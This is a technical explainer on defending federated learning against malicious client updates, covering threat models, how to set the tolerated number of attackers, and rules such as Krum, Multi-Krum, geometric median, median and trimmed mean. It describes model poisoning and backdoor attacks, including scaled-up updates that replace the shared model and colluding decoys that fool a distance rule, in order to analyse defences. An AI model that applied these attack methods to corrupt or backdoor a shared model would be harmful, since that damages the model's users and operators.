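# Robust aggregation against malicious updates in federated learning, and what secure aggregation prevents

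## The federated round and the malicious clients to plan for

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it is, on people's phones or inside hospitals and banks. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines the changes into a new version of the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the basic algorithm at Google. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists users of federated learning, including Google's Gboard keyboard for next-word prediction, Apple's Siri for speech recognition and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk.

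The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check that a contribution came from honest training, and a malicious client can send any numbers it likes. Robust aggregation is a family of defences in which the server compares the contributions and discards outliers or limits their influence. Many federated systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the contributions, so the server cannot compare them with one another.

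### One round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks the round into five steps. The server samples clients from those currently eligible; a phone typically has to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model, and each trains it on local data. The server then collects and combines the results, and applies the combined change to the shared model. On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices out of a population of a million to ten billion, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

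A round has n clients, and each sends an update, a vector of d numbers with one number for each parameter of the model. Even a small image classifier in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues had 1,663,370 parameters, so d is large. The operator sets the defence to tolerate f malicious clients in a round, but the true number in any round may be lower or higher.

If x is the current model and u₁, …, uₙ are the updates, plain averaging gives the next model as

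x + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

The original algorithm weights each client by the number of training examples it holds. This creates a small vulnerability of its own, since a client that overstates its count gains weight unless the server caps it. The weights do not matter for what follows, so we treat them as equal.

### Why an average fails against one client

Suppose clients 1 to n − 1 are honest, client n is malicious, and the attacker wants the average to come out as some vector U. It sends

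uₙ = nU − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁).

An attacker who knows the honest updates can make the average across n clients equal any value U by sending nU minus the sum of the honest updates. For example, suppose there are five clients and a single parameter, the four honest updates are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the attacker wants an average of −10. The honest updates sum to 4, so the attacker sends −54, which makes the total −50 and the average −10.

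Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates as λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ with non-zero weights, a single attacker can make the result any vector U by sending (U − λ₁u₁ − … − λₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁)/λₙ as uₙ. Changing the weights therefore does not help unless the attacker's weight is set to zero, and the server would have to know who the attacker is to do that.

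In their proof, Blanchard and colleagues assume that malicious clients, which the literature calls Byzantine, know every other client's update and can work together. A real phone usually has access only to its own data and the model it downloads. An attacker with only that information can still send nU, which makes the average U plus the honest clients' sum divided by n. The attacker then misses its target by the amount that honest training would have moved the model anyway, which is usually small late in training. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need a precise target. Against plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues multiply a harmful update by a constant such as 10²⁰, and one selected client is then enough.

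These updates are also easy to spot if the server can inspect them individually. A value of −54 stands out among values near 1, and robust aggregation rules exploit that difference. A careful attacker will accept less influence to make its updates harder to detect.

### False data, false updates, and what the attacker wants

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through a client. An attacker can do this in two ways. The first is to change the client's training data, for example by swapping labels, and let the client's unmodified software compute the update. The second is to take over the software and write the update vector directly.

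False data can only do what some false update could also do, so a defence that withstands arbitrary updates withstands false data too. The reverse does not hold, because some false updates cannot be produced by any training data. For example, Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the gradient of max(x, y) with respect to x is always 0 or 1, whereas an attacker who writes the update directly can put in any number. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) attacked a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To make the attack work half the time, they needed 8 compromised participants with false updates and 400 with false data.

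Falsifying data takes less access than falsifying updates, because the attacker only needs to influence what the device records, rather than break into the device and stay there. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore put the plausible share of compromised clients ten times higher for false data than for false updates. Avent and colleagues suggest that where false data is the only real threat, a defence against arbitrary updates may be stronger than necessary, and a more tailored rule might do better.

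Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want to lower the model's overall accuracy, and even a modest drop can be worthwhile to them. On FEMNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten characters, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe attacks that reduce accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82%. An operator who has never seen the clean result has no particular reason to suspect that the model could do better than 80%.

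Other attackers want a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image classifiers to label cars with a racing stripe as birds, and word predictors to finish certain sentences with the attacker's word. The models still worked on other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the change. One attacker, selected for a single round, scaled up its update until it almost entirely replaced the shared model, which then reached 100% success on the backdoor task.

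It is less clear how long such a backdoor lasts. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats replacement near the end of training as highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as a success if the backdoor works for even one round, and found that an attacker controlling under 1% of participants could stop the model from unlearning it. The two accounts are compatible. However, a backdoor inserted just before the operator ships the model has very few rounds in which to fade.

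The choice of defence depends on the attacker's aim. A rule that keeps the combined update close to the honest average limits the damage to overall accuracy. But a backdoor may need only a small, well-placed deviation, and Avent and colleagues report that defences built to protect overall accuracy often fail against backdoors. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since an attack that ruins the model for everyone except a small group resembles a backdoor that spares the group instead of targeting it.

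### The malicious client and the curious server

All of this assumes that the server doesn't try to corrupt the model. Blanchard and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it is necessary because a malicious server could corrupt the model without any client's help. The standard adversary in secure aggregation is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol correctly but studies everything it receives to learn about the clients' data.

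An update can reveal a user's data even though the data never leaves the phone. McMahan and colleagues give the simplest case, a text model with one weight for each word in the vocabulary, whose input records which words occur. If a user never typed a word, its input is zero, and so is the gradient for its weight. The non-zero entries of the update therefore show which words the user typed. Larger networks mix their inputs more thoroughly, which makes the data harder to recover, but not impossible. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inference attacks, which establish facts such as whether a given record was in the training data, from reconstruction attacks, which try to recover the training examples themselves.

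Adding up many clients' updates obscures this. In the word example, the non-zero entries of the sum show which words somebody in the group typed, but not who typed them. A more aggressive server could still cheat by sending different models to different users and learning from how their updates differ. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), which proposes a secure aggregation protocol, includes such a server in its threat model.

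| | Malicious client | Curious server |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | a worse model, or a backdoor | information about clients' data |
| What it can do | send any vector, alone or with others | read every message it receives |
| Usual defence | the server compares individual updates | the server sees only a sum |

The two defences in the last row conflict because robust aggregation relies on seeing individual clients' updates, which secure aggregation hides. An operator should write down which of these adversaries it expects before picking a rule, since a system with a fully trusted server can use any rule.

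### How to choose f

Setting f to the share of clients that might be malicious times n makes it far too low. If 1% of a large population is compromised and the server samples 100 clients at random, this gives f = 1, which is only the expected number of malicious clients. The actual number varies from round to round, and a robust rule gives no guarantee in a round where it exceeds f.

In a large population, the number of malicious clients in the sample follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k malicious clients is C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from 100. These probabilities add up to 0.9966 for k = 0 to 4, so 5 or more malicious clients appear in about 3 of every 1,000 rounds. Because training runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds, the last column below is the one to use for planning.

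| f | Chance that one round has more than f malicious clients | Chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | practically certain |
| 4 | 0.34% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 41% |
| 6 | 0.007% | 7% |
| 7 | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

To be 99% sure that none of 1,000 rounds includes more than f malicious clients, the operator needs f = 7, seven times the expected number. A single round above that limit does not necessarily ruin the model, but it may be enough to plant a backdoor.

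Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a formula that avoids the summation. Let q be the malicious share of the population, T the number of rounds and p the probability with which the limit should hold in all of them. It is enough that f/n lies between q and ½ and that

n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(f/n, q), where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

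For the example above the formula gives f = 9, a little more cautious than the exact answer.

Setting f higher protects against more malicious clients but increases the error that remains however long training runs. In the analysis of Allouah and colleagues, this error grows in proportion to f/n for a good rule, and also with the differences between honest clients' data. The value of f must also stay below n/2, since no rule can distinguish a malicious majority from an honest one.

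Small samples reach that limit quickly. For 150 clients of whom 15 are malicious, Allouah and colleagues calculate that the server must sample at least 26 clients per round, with f set to 11, for 99% confidence over 500 rounds. The aggregation rule must therefore tolerate 42% of the sample being malicious, even though only 10% of the population is. When they raised the number of malicious clients to 30, training failed in their experiments whenever the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. Larger samples reduce the error, but beyond a certain size the improvement is small.

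The calculation also assumes that malicious clients are available no more often than honest ones, which is optimistic for phones. An honest phone is available when it is charging and idle overnight, whereas an attacker can keep its devices charging and idle all day, or register many fake ones. The q in the formula should therefore be the malicious share of the clients eligible when the server samples, which may be well above the malicious share of all installations. Dropouts raise a similar problem. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the phones in a round to fail or disconnect. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat this as harmless because it affects both kinds of client equally, but an attacker has a strong incentive to keep its own devices connected.

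A consortium of institutions typically has between 2 and 100 members, and all of them take part in every round, so random sampling doesn't affect how many compromised members are in a round. The members have to decide how many of them could plausibly be compromised. A compromised member can attack in every round and adapt over time. On a phone network, a given device will probably take part only once, which limits what it can do but also stops the server from building a record of its behaviour.

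Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates from such institutions unlikely, given contracts and professionally maintained software, and they study only false data in this setting. Their judgment of the likelihood is fair, but a compromised member could still do considerable damage, because one member out of ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round. Ten hospitals that plan for one compromised member would set f = 1 for every round. In a federation of only two members, no setting works, because two conflicting updates don't show which one is false.

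## Selecting updates by distance: Krum and Multi-Krum

A server that can see every update can measure the distances between them. Honest clients start the round from the same model and train it for the same task, so their updates should lie fairly close together. An update that moves the model somewhere else has to lie apart from them. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks the update with the closest neighbours and applies it instead of the average. Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

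### Why the update closest to all others can be malicious

The obvious way to find a central update is to choose the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This works against one malicious client. If its update lies far from the rest, its total contains n − 1 large distances, while each honest update's total contains only one.

Two malicious clients can defeat a rule that selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This sum is smallest at the mean of all the updates and grows with distance from it, so the rule always selects the update nearest the mean. One malicious client sends an update far from the others, which shifts the mean just as it would under plain averaging. The other sends an update equal to the resulting mean, and the rule selects it.

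For example, suppose five honest clients send the one-parameter updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients want the server to use 10. One sends 10 and the other sends a decoy of 55, which makes the mean of all seven updates (5 + 10 + 55) / 7 = 10. The total squared distance from 10 to the other updates is about 2,430. The lowest total for an honest update is about 2,972, for 1.2, so the server picks 10. To make the server pick any other value b, the malicious clients send b and a decoy of 6b − 5.

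Blanchard and colleagues also considered a safer rule, in which the server examines every group of n − f updates and keeps the group with the smallest diameter. Distant decoys do not help an attacker against this rule, but with 100 clients and f = 20 the server would have to examine about 5 × 10²⁰ groups.

### How Krum scores an update

Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours only, which takes distant decoys out of the honest clients' scores. The server does the following in each round:

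1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The total is the update's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score. If several share the lowest score, it takes the one from the client with the smallest identifier.

With n = 7 and f = 2, Krum scores each update using its three nearest neighbours. If both malicious clients now send 10, the scores are as follows.

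| Update | Three nearest other updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, and either 0.8 or 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 10 (each of the two) | the other 10, 1.2, 1.1 | 156.65 |

Three honest updates, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, tie for the lowest score, so Krum returns the one whose client has the smallest identifier. The mean of the honest updates is 1.0, while the mean of all seven updates is 3.57.

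The two malicious updates are identical, so each adds nothing to the other's score. But each score counts three neighbours, so it also includes two honest updates almost 9 away. The decoy attack fails for the same reason. If the malicious clients send 10 and 55, the score of the update 10 rises to about 238 and the honest scores stay the same.

In general, a malicious update has at most f − 1 accomplices, so at least n − 2f − 1 of its n − f − 2 neighbours are honest. Blanchard and colleagues use a slightly looser count in their proof, n − 2f − 2, and this number has to be positive. That gives Krum's condition on the number of clients:

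n > 2f + 2.

Tolerating one malicious client therefore takes at least 5 clients, and tolerating 20 takes at least 43. With ten hospitals, f can be at most 3. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller n would be enough.

Krum takes O(n²(d + log n)) time per round. The server computes a distance for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of updates, and each distance takes a pass over all d coordinates. Sorting the distances adds the log n term, which is negligible beside d. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters and 100 clients, the server computes about 8.2 billion coordinate differences, roughly 50 times the work of averaging. The work grows linearly with the size of the model, which makes Krum usable on neural networks, but it grows with the square of the number of clients. With 5,000 clients, Krum takes about 2,500 times as much work as averaging.

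### Why a selected malicious update must lie near honest ones

Krum can still select a malicious update, but only if that update lies close to honest ones. The argument for this guarantee relies on counting neighbours.

If Krum selects a malicious update B, then B's score is no higher than that of any honest update V. The attacker cannot inflate V's score at will, even though V's neighbours may include malicious updates whose positions the attacker controls. V's score includes the distances to only the nearest n − f − 2 of the n − 1 other updates, which leaves out f + 1. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far from V as every neighbour included in the score. Every distance in V's score is therefore no larger than some distance between two honest updates.

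Let D be the largest distance between any two honest updates. V's score is then at most (n − f − 2)D². B's score includes its squared distances to at least n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours, so the average of those squared distances is at most

D² × (n − f − 2) / (n − 2f − 1).

In the seven-client example, D is 0.4 and the limit on the squared distance is 0.16 × 3/2 = 0.24, so a selected malicious update must lie within about 0.49 of some honest update. For 100 clients and f = 20, the limit on the distance is about 1.15 D. Blanchard and colleagues follow the same steps in their full proof but use the expected distance between two random honest updates instead of the largest distance.

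A small deviation can still move the result. If the two malicious clients send 1.3 instead of 10, the update 1.2 gains two neighbours at a distance of 0.1, and its score falls to 0.03, now the lowest. Krum therefore returns 1.2, the most extreme honest update. The plain mean of the seven updates would have been 1.09, closer to the honest mean of 1.0. Krum gives up some accuracy against mild attacks in return for protection against extreme ones, and the known attacks on Krum exploit this.

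### The 2017 condition on gradient noise

An update that lies near the honest ones may not improve the model. An honest client computes its gradient on a sample of data, so its update is the true gradient g plus random noise. If the noise is much larger than g, honest updates point in widely different directions, and an update among them may point the wrong way.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, and that the noise has a typical length (root mean square) of √d·σ, where σ is the noise per coordinate. They prove that Krum works if

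η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

Here, a rule "works" if it is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient. This requires its expected output to have an inner product with g of at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖², where sin α is the left side of the condition divided by the right side, so the step reduces the model's error on average. The output also must not vary too wildly compared with an honest gradient.

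For n = 100 and f = 20, the inner fraction is (1,560 + 31,600) / 58, or about 572. Adding n − f = 80 gives 652, doubling gives 1,303, and the square root is about 36. The noise in each honest update must therefore be shorter than about 1/36 of the gradient's length.

Averaging over a batch of b training examples divides a client's noise by √b. If the noise from a single example has the same length as the gradient, each client needs a batch of at least 1,304 examples, which is more than many phones hold. The required batch also grows as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks near a good model while the noise usually doesn't. If the gradient halves and the noise stays the same, the batch must be four times as large.

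Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this in their convergence theorem, which states that the model reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η·√d·σ. Inside that region, malicious clients can exploit the noise to bias the result. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) reports that assumptions of this type often fail in practice, and that the defences built on them then fail against malicious clients. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proves that no aggregation rule can satisfy the condition once honest clients add random noise to protect their privacy.

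Part of the factor of 36 comes from the method of proof. With f = 0 the formula still gives √(2n), about 14 for 100 clients, even though nobody is attacking. Blanchard and colleagues ask whether a smaller factor would do, but Krum does need some condition of this kind. If the noise is spread over many coordinates, two honest updates differ by two independent portions of noise, so their squared distance is about 2dσ². A malicious update b differs from an honest one by only one portion of noise plus the gap between b and g, so that squared distance is about dσ² + ‖b − g‖². If b lies within √d·σ of g, it has closer neighbours than any honest update has, and Krum selects it. When the noise is longer than the gradient, b can be a vector of zeros or even a short vector that points backwards. For 100 clients and f = 20, the factor that Krum needs is therefore between 1 and 36.

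The condition is also sufficient but not necessary for robust training in general. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a variant of Krum converges under ordinary assumptions about noise if each client sends a running average of its gradients over past rounds instead of its latest gradient.

### Multi-Krum

Krum keeps one update and discards the rest. If a server collects 100 updates and none are malicious, it still applies only a single noisy one, although averaging all 100 would have reduced the noise tenfold.

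Blanchard and colleagues suggested two ways to use more of the updates. The server can run Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until it has m updates to average. This multiplies the computation by m. Alternatively, it can compute the scores once and average the m updates with the lowest scores, which takes no more computation than Krum. People now call this second version Multi-Krum, and its robustness was an open problem in 2017.

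In the seven-client example with two updates of 10, Multi-Krum with m = 5 averages the five honest updates and returns 1.0, regardless of the clients' identifiers. With m = 6, it has to include one of the 10s and returns 2.5. The operator should therefore set m no higher than n − f. Against the milder attack with two updates of 1.3, Multi-Krum with m = 5 selects the honest update of 1.2, both malicious updates, and two of the other three central updates. It returns between 1.14 and 1.18, depending on how the server breaks ties, which is slightly better than Krum's 1.2 but worse than the plain mean.

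Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, implements Multi-Krum in *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*. The operator specifies the number of malicious clients and the number of updates to select. Setting the second number to 1 gives Krum. The code compares the clients' full parameter vectors instead of their changes to the model, which gives the same distances because every client started the round from the same parameters.

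A proof for Multi-Krum appeared in 2019 in *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report on AggregaThor, a system for training with malicious participants. It covers m up to n − f − 2 and relies on the same kind of noise condition as the 2017 proof for Krum. According to the proof, each selected update points, on average, within a certain angle of the true gradient, so their average stays within the same angle. One step is doubtful because it applies an inequality to the selected update with the worst score, but the inequality is certain to hold only for the update with the best score.

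The same report estimates that when no client is malicious, Multi-Krum learns at about √(m/n) times the speed of averaging. With 100 clients, this is 88% of the speed of averaging if Multi-Krum selects m = 78 updates, and 10% if it selects only one, as Krum does.

### The robustness coefficient

The 2017 condition depends on the noise, so it cannot describe an aggregation rule by itself. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a number that does. Take any n vectors, call any n − f of them honest, and compare two quantities: the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean, and the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. The robustness coefficient κ* is the largest value that the ratio of the first to the second can reach:

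κ* = max ‖output − honest mean‖² / (average of ‖honest update − honest mean‖²).

The maximum covers every set of vectors and every choice of which vectors are honest, so the definition does not depend on assumptions about noise or what the attacker knows. Strictly, it is a supremum, since a rule may approach the value without reaching it. A rule is robust if κ* is finite.

In the seven-client example, the honest updates have an average squared distance of 0.02 from their mean. Two malicious updates of 1.3 move Krum's output by 0.2, so the ratio of the squared shift to that average is 0.04/0.02 = 2. Two updates of 10 move the plain mean by 2.57, for a ratio of about 331. This ratio grows without limit as the malicious values increase, so the plain mean has no finite coefficient.

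Bareilles and colleagues prove an upper limit for Krum with an argument about overlapping groups. Take the update x that Krum selects, together with its nearest neighbours, to make a group of n − f updates. The honest updates also form a group of n − f. Two groups of that size among n updates must share at least n − 2f members, so x has at least n − 2f honest updates in its neighbourhood. The score of x is also low, because the honest updates' own average score is at most twice the honest average squared distance, and x scores no worse than they do. Putting the two facts together gives

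κ* ≤ (1 + √2)² × (n − f)/(n − 2f) for Krum.

This holds for Multi-Krum as well. If m is large enough, a second bound is better:

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × ( (√(n − 2f) + √(2f))/√m + f/m )² for Multi-Krum.

This is the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust by this measure, though the paper presents it more broadly as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Unlike the 2019 proof, it needs no noise condition. The paper's version of the score counts one more neighbour than the 2017 version, and its bounds require only n > 2f.

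No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), since the server cannot determine which n − f updates are honest. The table below gives the known limits for n = 100 and f = 20. The last column is the square root of the upper limit, which is the largest possible error in units of the honest updates' typical distance from their mean.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
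| Any rule | 0.33 | no general limit | no general limit |
| Krum | 1.58 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 80 | 1.33 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

Multi-Krum has the better guarantee, but the two ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that its coefficient is smaller at this setting. The upper limit for Multi-Krum is also loose in some cases. When f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the mean of the honest updates and makes no error, yet the formula gives 1.

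The lower limit for Multi-Krum comes from an example that an operator might meet. Of 100 clients, 60 honest ones send 0, 20 honest ones send −1, and 20 malicious ones send a value just below 1, which is no more extreme than an honest client with unusual data would send. The malicious updates are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1 updates are, so their scores are slightly lower. Multi-Krum with m = 80 therefore keeps the 60 zeros and all 20 malicious updates, and drops the 20 updates of −1. It returns about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25.

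Krum has a different weakness because it must return one of the clients' updates, whereas an average can fall between them. Suppose 49 honest clients send 1 and 31 send 0, so the honest mean is about 0.61. If 20 malicious clients also send 0, Krum returns 0.

The guarantee also depends on how f compares with n. At f = 7, which the earlier calculation gave for 100 clients drawn from a population with 1% compromised, the upper limits are about 6.3 for Krum and 2.2 for Multi-Krum with m = 93. For a sample of 26 clients with f = 11, both limits are 21.9 because the second bound no longer improves on the first. Multi-Krum's limit also depends on m, and with n = 100 and f = 20 it is lower than Krum's only when m is at least 50.

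When the server can see the updates, Multi-Krum with m close to n − f is therefore a better default than Krum. In the experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite, Multi-Krum was both more robust and faster. When f has to be set close to n/2, Multi-Krum's formal guarantee is neither better nor worse than Krum's.

### What the coefficient promises about training

The coefficient describes a single round of aggregation. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, connect it to the whole of training. Suppose each honest client sends the gradient over all its data, and let G² be an upper limit, at every model, on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. After T rounds with a suitable step size, the server can pick out a model at which the mean honest gradient satisfies

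‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L × (initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T,

where κ is any upper limit on the rule's coefficient and L measures how quickly the gradients change as the model changes. The second term vanishes with more rounds. The first stays, however long training runs.

If all honest clients have the same data, G is zero, and any finite κ is enough for training to approach a point where the honest gradient is zero, even with f malicious clients in every round. If their data differ, the upper limits for n = 100 and f = 20 guarantee a final gradient no longer than 5.6 G with Krum and 4.2 G with Multi-Krum. When clients' data differ a lot, the untrained model's gradient may already be shorter than 5.6 G, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee that training with Krum will shorten it.

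A mediocre model can also have a short gradient, which means only that small changes to the parameters would barely reduce the honest clients' average loss. The model may still contain a backdoor, because the honest clients' data may include none of the inputs that trigger it. The theorem also does not cover clients that take several training steps before they report. Since κ* describes the worst case over all possible updates, a rule with a large coefficient may still do well against the attacks that actually occur.

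The coefficient also limits only the total length of the error, not how it is spread across coordinates. An attacker can concentrate all of the permitted error in a few of the d coordinates, where it may be much larger than the differences between honest updates.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is an older distance rule. It is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the updates, and it does not have to be one of them. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median.

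Leaving out the squares removes the weakness that the two colluders exploited at the start. Squaring makes an update pull the minimum towards itself more strongly the further away it is, whereas with plain distances every update pulls equally hard. For the updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10, the geometric median is 1.1, and moving one of the 10s to 55 does not change it.

The geometric median has no formula in higher dimensions, so the server has to approximate it by repeated calculation. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that some methods for doing this require a lot of computation when d is large. Krum needs only the pairwise distances, but the computation required to find them grows as n².

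Krum and the geometric median offer similar protection. Allouah and colleagues find that, apart from constant factors, the coefficient is at most 1 + f/(n − 2f) for Krum and the square of that for the geometric median. Neither expression approaches zero as f becomes small compared with n, although the lower limit for all rules does. With either rule, an operator who expects very few malicious clients is therefore left with an error that does not shrink to zero, and has reason to prefer a rule that removes suspicious updates and averages most of the updates.

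## Filtering each coordinate: median, trimmed mean and Bulyan

A server can also filter individual numbers instead of whole updates. For each of the model's d parameters, it has n values, one from each client. To limit the effect of wrong values, it can take the median, or it can drop the highest and lowest values and average the rest, which gives the trimmed mean. The d results form one vector. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both methods for training with malicious participants.

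### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values of each coordinate and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if n is even. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the f largest and f smallest values and averages the n − 2f that remain.

In the Krum example, the seven one-parameter updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10, with f = 2. The median is the fourth value, 1.1. The trimmed mean drops 0.8, 0.9 and both 10s and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which also gives 1.1. Both results stay at 1.1 if the malicious clients send a million instead of 10, or if they send 1.3, the milder attack that moved Krum to 1.2. Whatever the two malicious clients send, both rules return a value between 0.9 and 1.1.

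A malicious value that survives the trimming must lie between two honest ones. The server removed f larger values, and at most f − 1 of those came from the other malicious clients, so at least one came from an honest client. The same is true of the f smaller values it removed. The median is the trimmed mean with as much trimming as possible, so the same holds for the median.

The trimmed mean needs values left to average after trimming, so n must be greater than 2f. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, give the same limit for the median, f ≤ ⌈n/2⌉ − 1. With either method, ten hospitals could tolerate four compromised members, compared with three under Krum. The median has no parameter to set, but the trimmed mean requires the operator to choose f, and if the choice is too low, extreme malicious values stay in the average.

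Both rules need little computation. Sorting every coordinate takes O(dn log n) time. A selection algorithm, which finds the middle value without sorting the whole list, takes O(dn) on average, the same order as plain averaging. Krum takes about n times as long. Xie and colleagues also cite an approximation of the geometric median that runs in nearly linear time.

Filtering each coordinate separately can produce an update that no client sent. If three clients send (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), the median of each coordinate is 2, so the server applies (2, 2). In three dimensions, the median can even lack a property that all the clients' updates share. The coordinates of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) add up to 1 in each update, but the median is (0, 0, 0), whose coordinates add up to 0.

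Filtering each coordinate separately helps when the bad values are scattered across clients. Xie and colleagues consider an attacker who alters data in transit and corrupts a few coordinates of every client's update. They prove that any rule that returns one client's update, as Krum does, fails here because no update is clean. The coordinate-wise median still works as long as fewer than half the values in each coordinate are wrong.

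Their convergence condition for the median is also easier to meet than the 2017 condition for Krum, because √(n − f) replaces η(n, f) in the same formula. For n = 100 and f = 20, the factor is 8.9 instead of 36. If the noise from a single example has the same norm as the gradient, each client needs a batch of at least 81 examples instead of 1,304.

To resist attacks, the median discards some honest data. With 20 clients training on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues found that the median learned slightly more slowly than averaging when nobody attacked, though still faster than Krum. They propose a variant that discards less, mean-around-median, which averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. In the seven-update example, it returns the honest mean, 1.0, when the two malicious updates are 10. When they are 1.3, it returns 1.1 or 1.18,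 depending on how the server breaks ties.

### How the error shrinks with more data

Let s be the number of training examples on each client. Yin and colleagues prove that after enough rounds the distance between the trained model and the best possible one is of the order of

(f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) for the trimmed mean, and

(f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s for the median.

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d. The table gives their terms for n = 100 and f = 20.

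| Term | Cause | s = 10 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (f/n)/√s | malicious clients, in proportion to their share | 0.063 | 0.0063 |
| 1/√(ns) | limited data, even without an attack | 0.032 | 0.0032 |
| 1/s (median only) | skewed gradients | 0.1 | 0.001 |

One client's gradient differs from the true gradient by order 1/√s, and malicious clients can shift the result by f/n times that amount. Recruiting more clients doesn't reduce this error if the malicious share stays the same. The error vanishes as that share goes to zero, so with very few malicious clients the trimmed mean comes close to plain averaging.

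The 1/s term exists because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. If four clients send 0 and one sends 5, the mean is 1 and the median is 0. Averaging over more examples makes the distribution of each client's value more symmetric, so the term shrinks as s grows, but adding clients doesn't reduce it. The term stops mattering once s is about as large as n. In a round with 5,000 phones and a few dozen examples on each, s is far smaller than n, so the trimmed mean has the better guarantee.

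Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, which makes it order-optimal in f/n, n and s, under the following assumptions:

- The honest clients' examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and each client computes its gradient over all s of its examples.
- The loss is smooth, and the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and has a single minimum.
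- The partial derivatives are sub-exponential, so extreme values are at least exponentially rare.
- The share that the server trims at each end is at least the malicious share, at most a constant multiple of it, and safely below one half.

For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove only that training passes through a model with a small gradient. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, say that both the assumption of sub-exponential gradients and the median's assumption of limited skewness are hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice.

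The theorem for the median also requires the number of clients in a round to exceed 4d times a logarithm, where d is the number of parameters. This condition excludes almost every neural network. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters, it requires more than 6.6 million clients.

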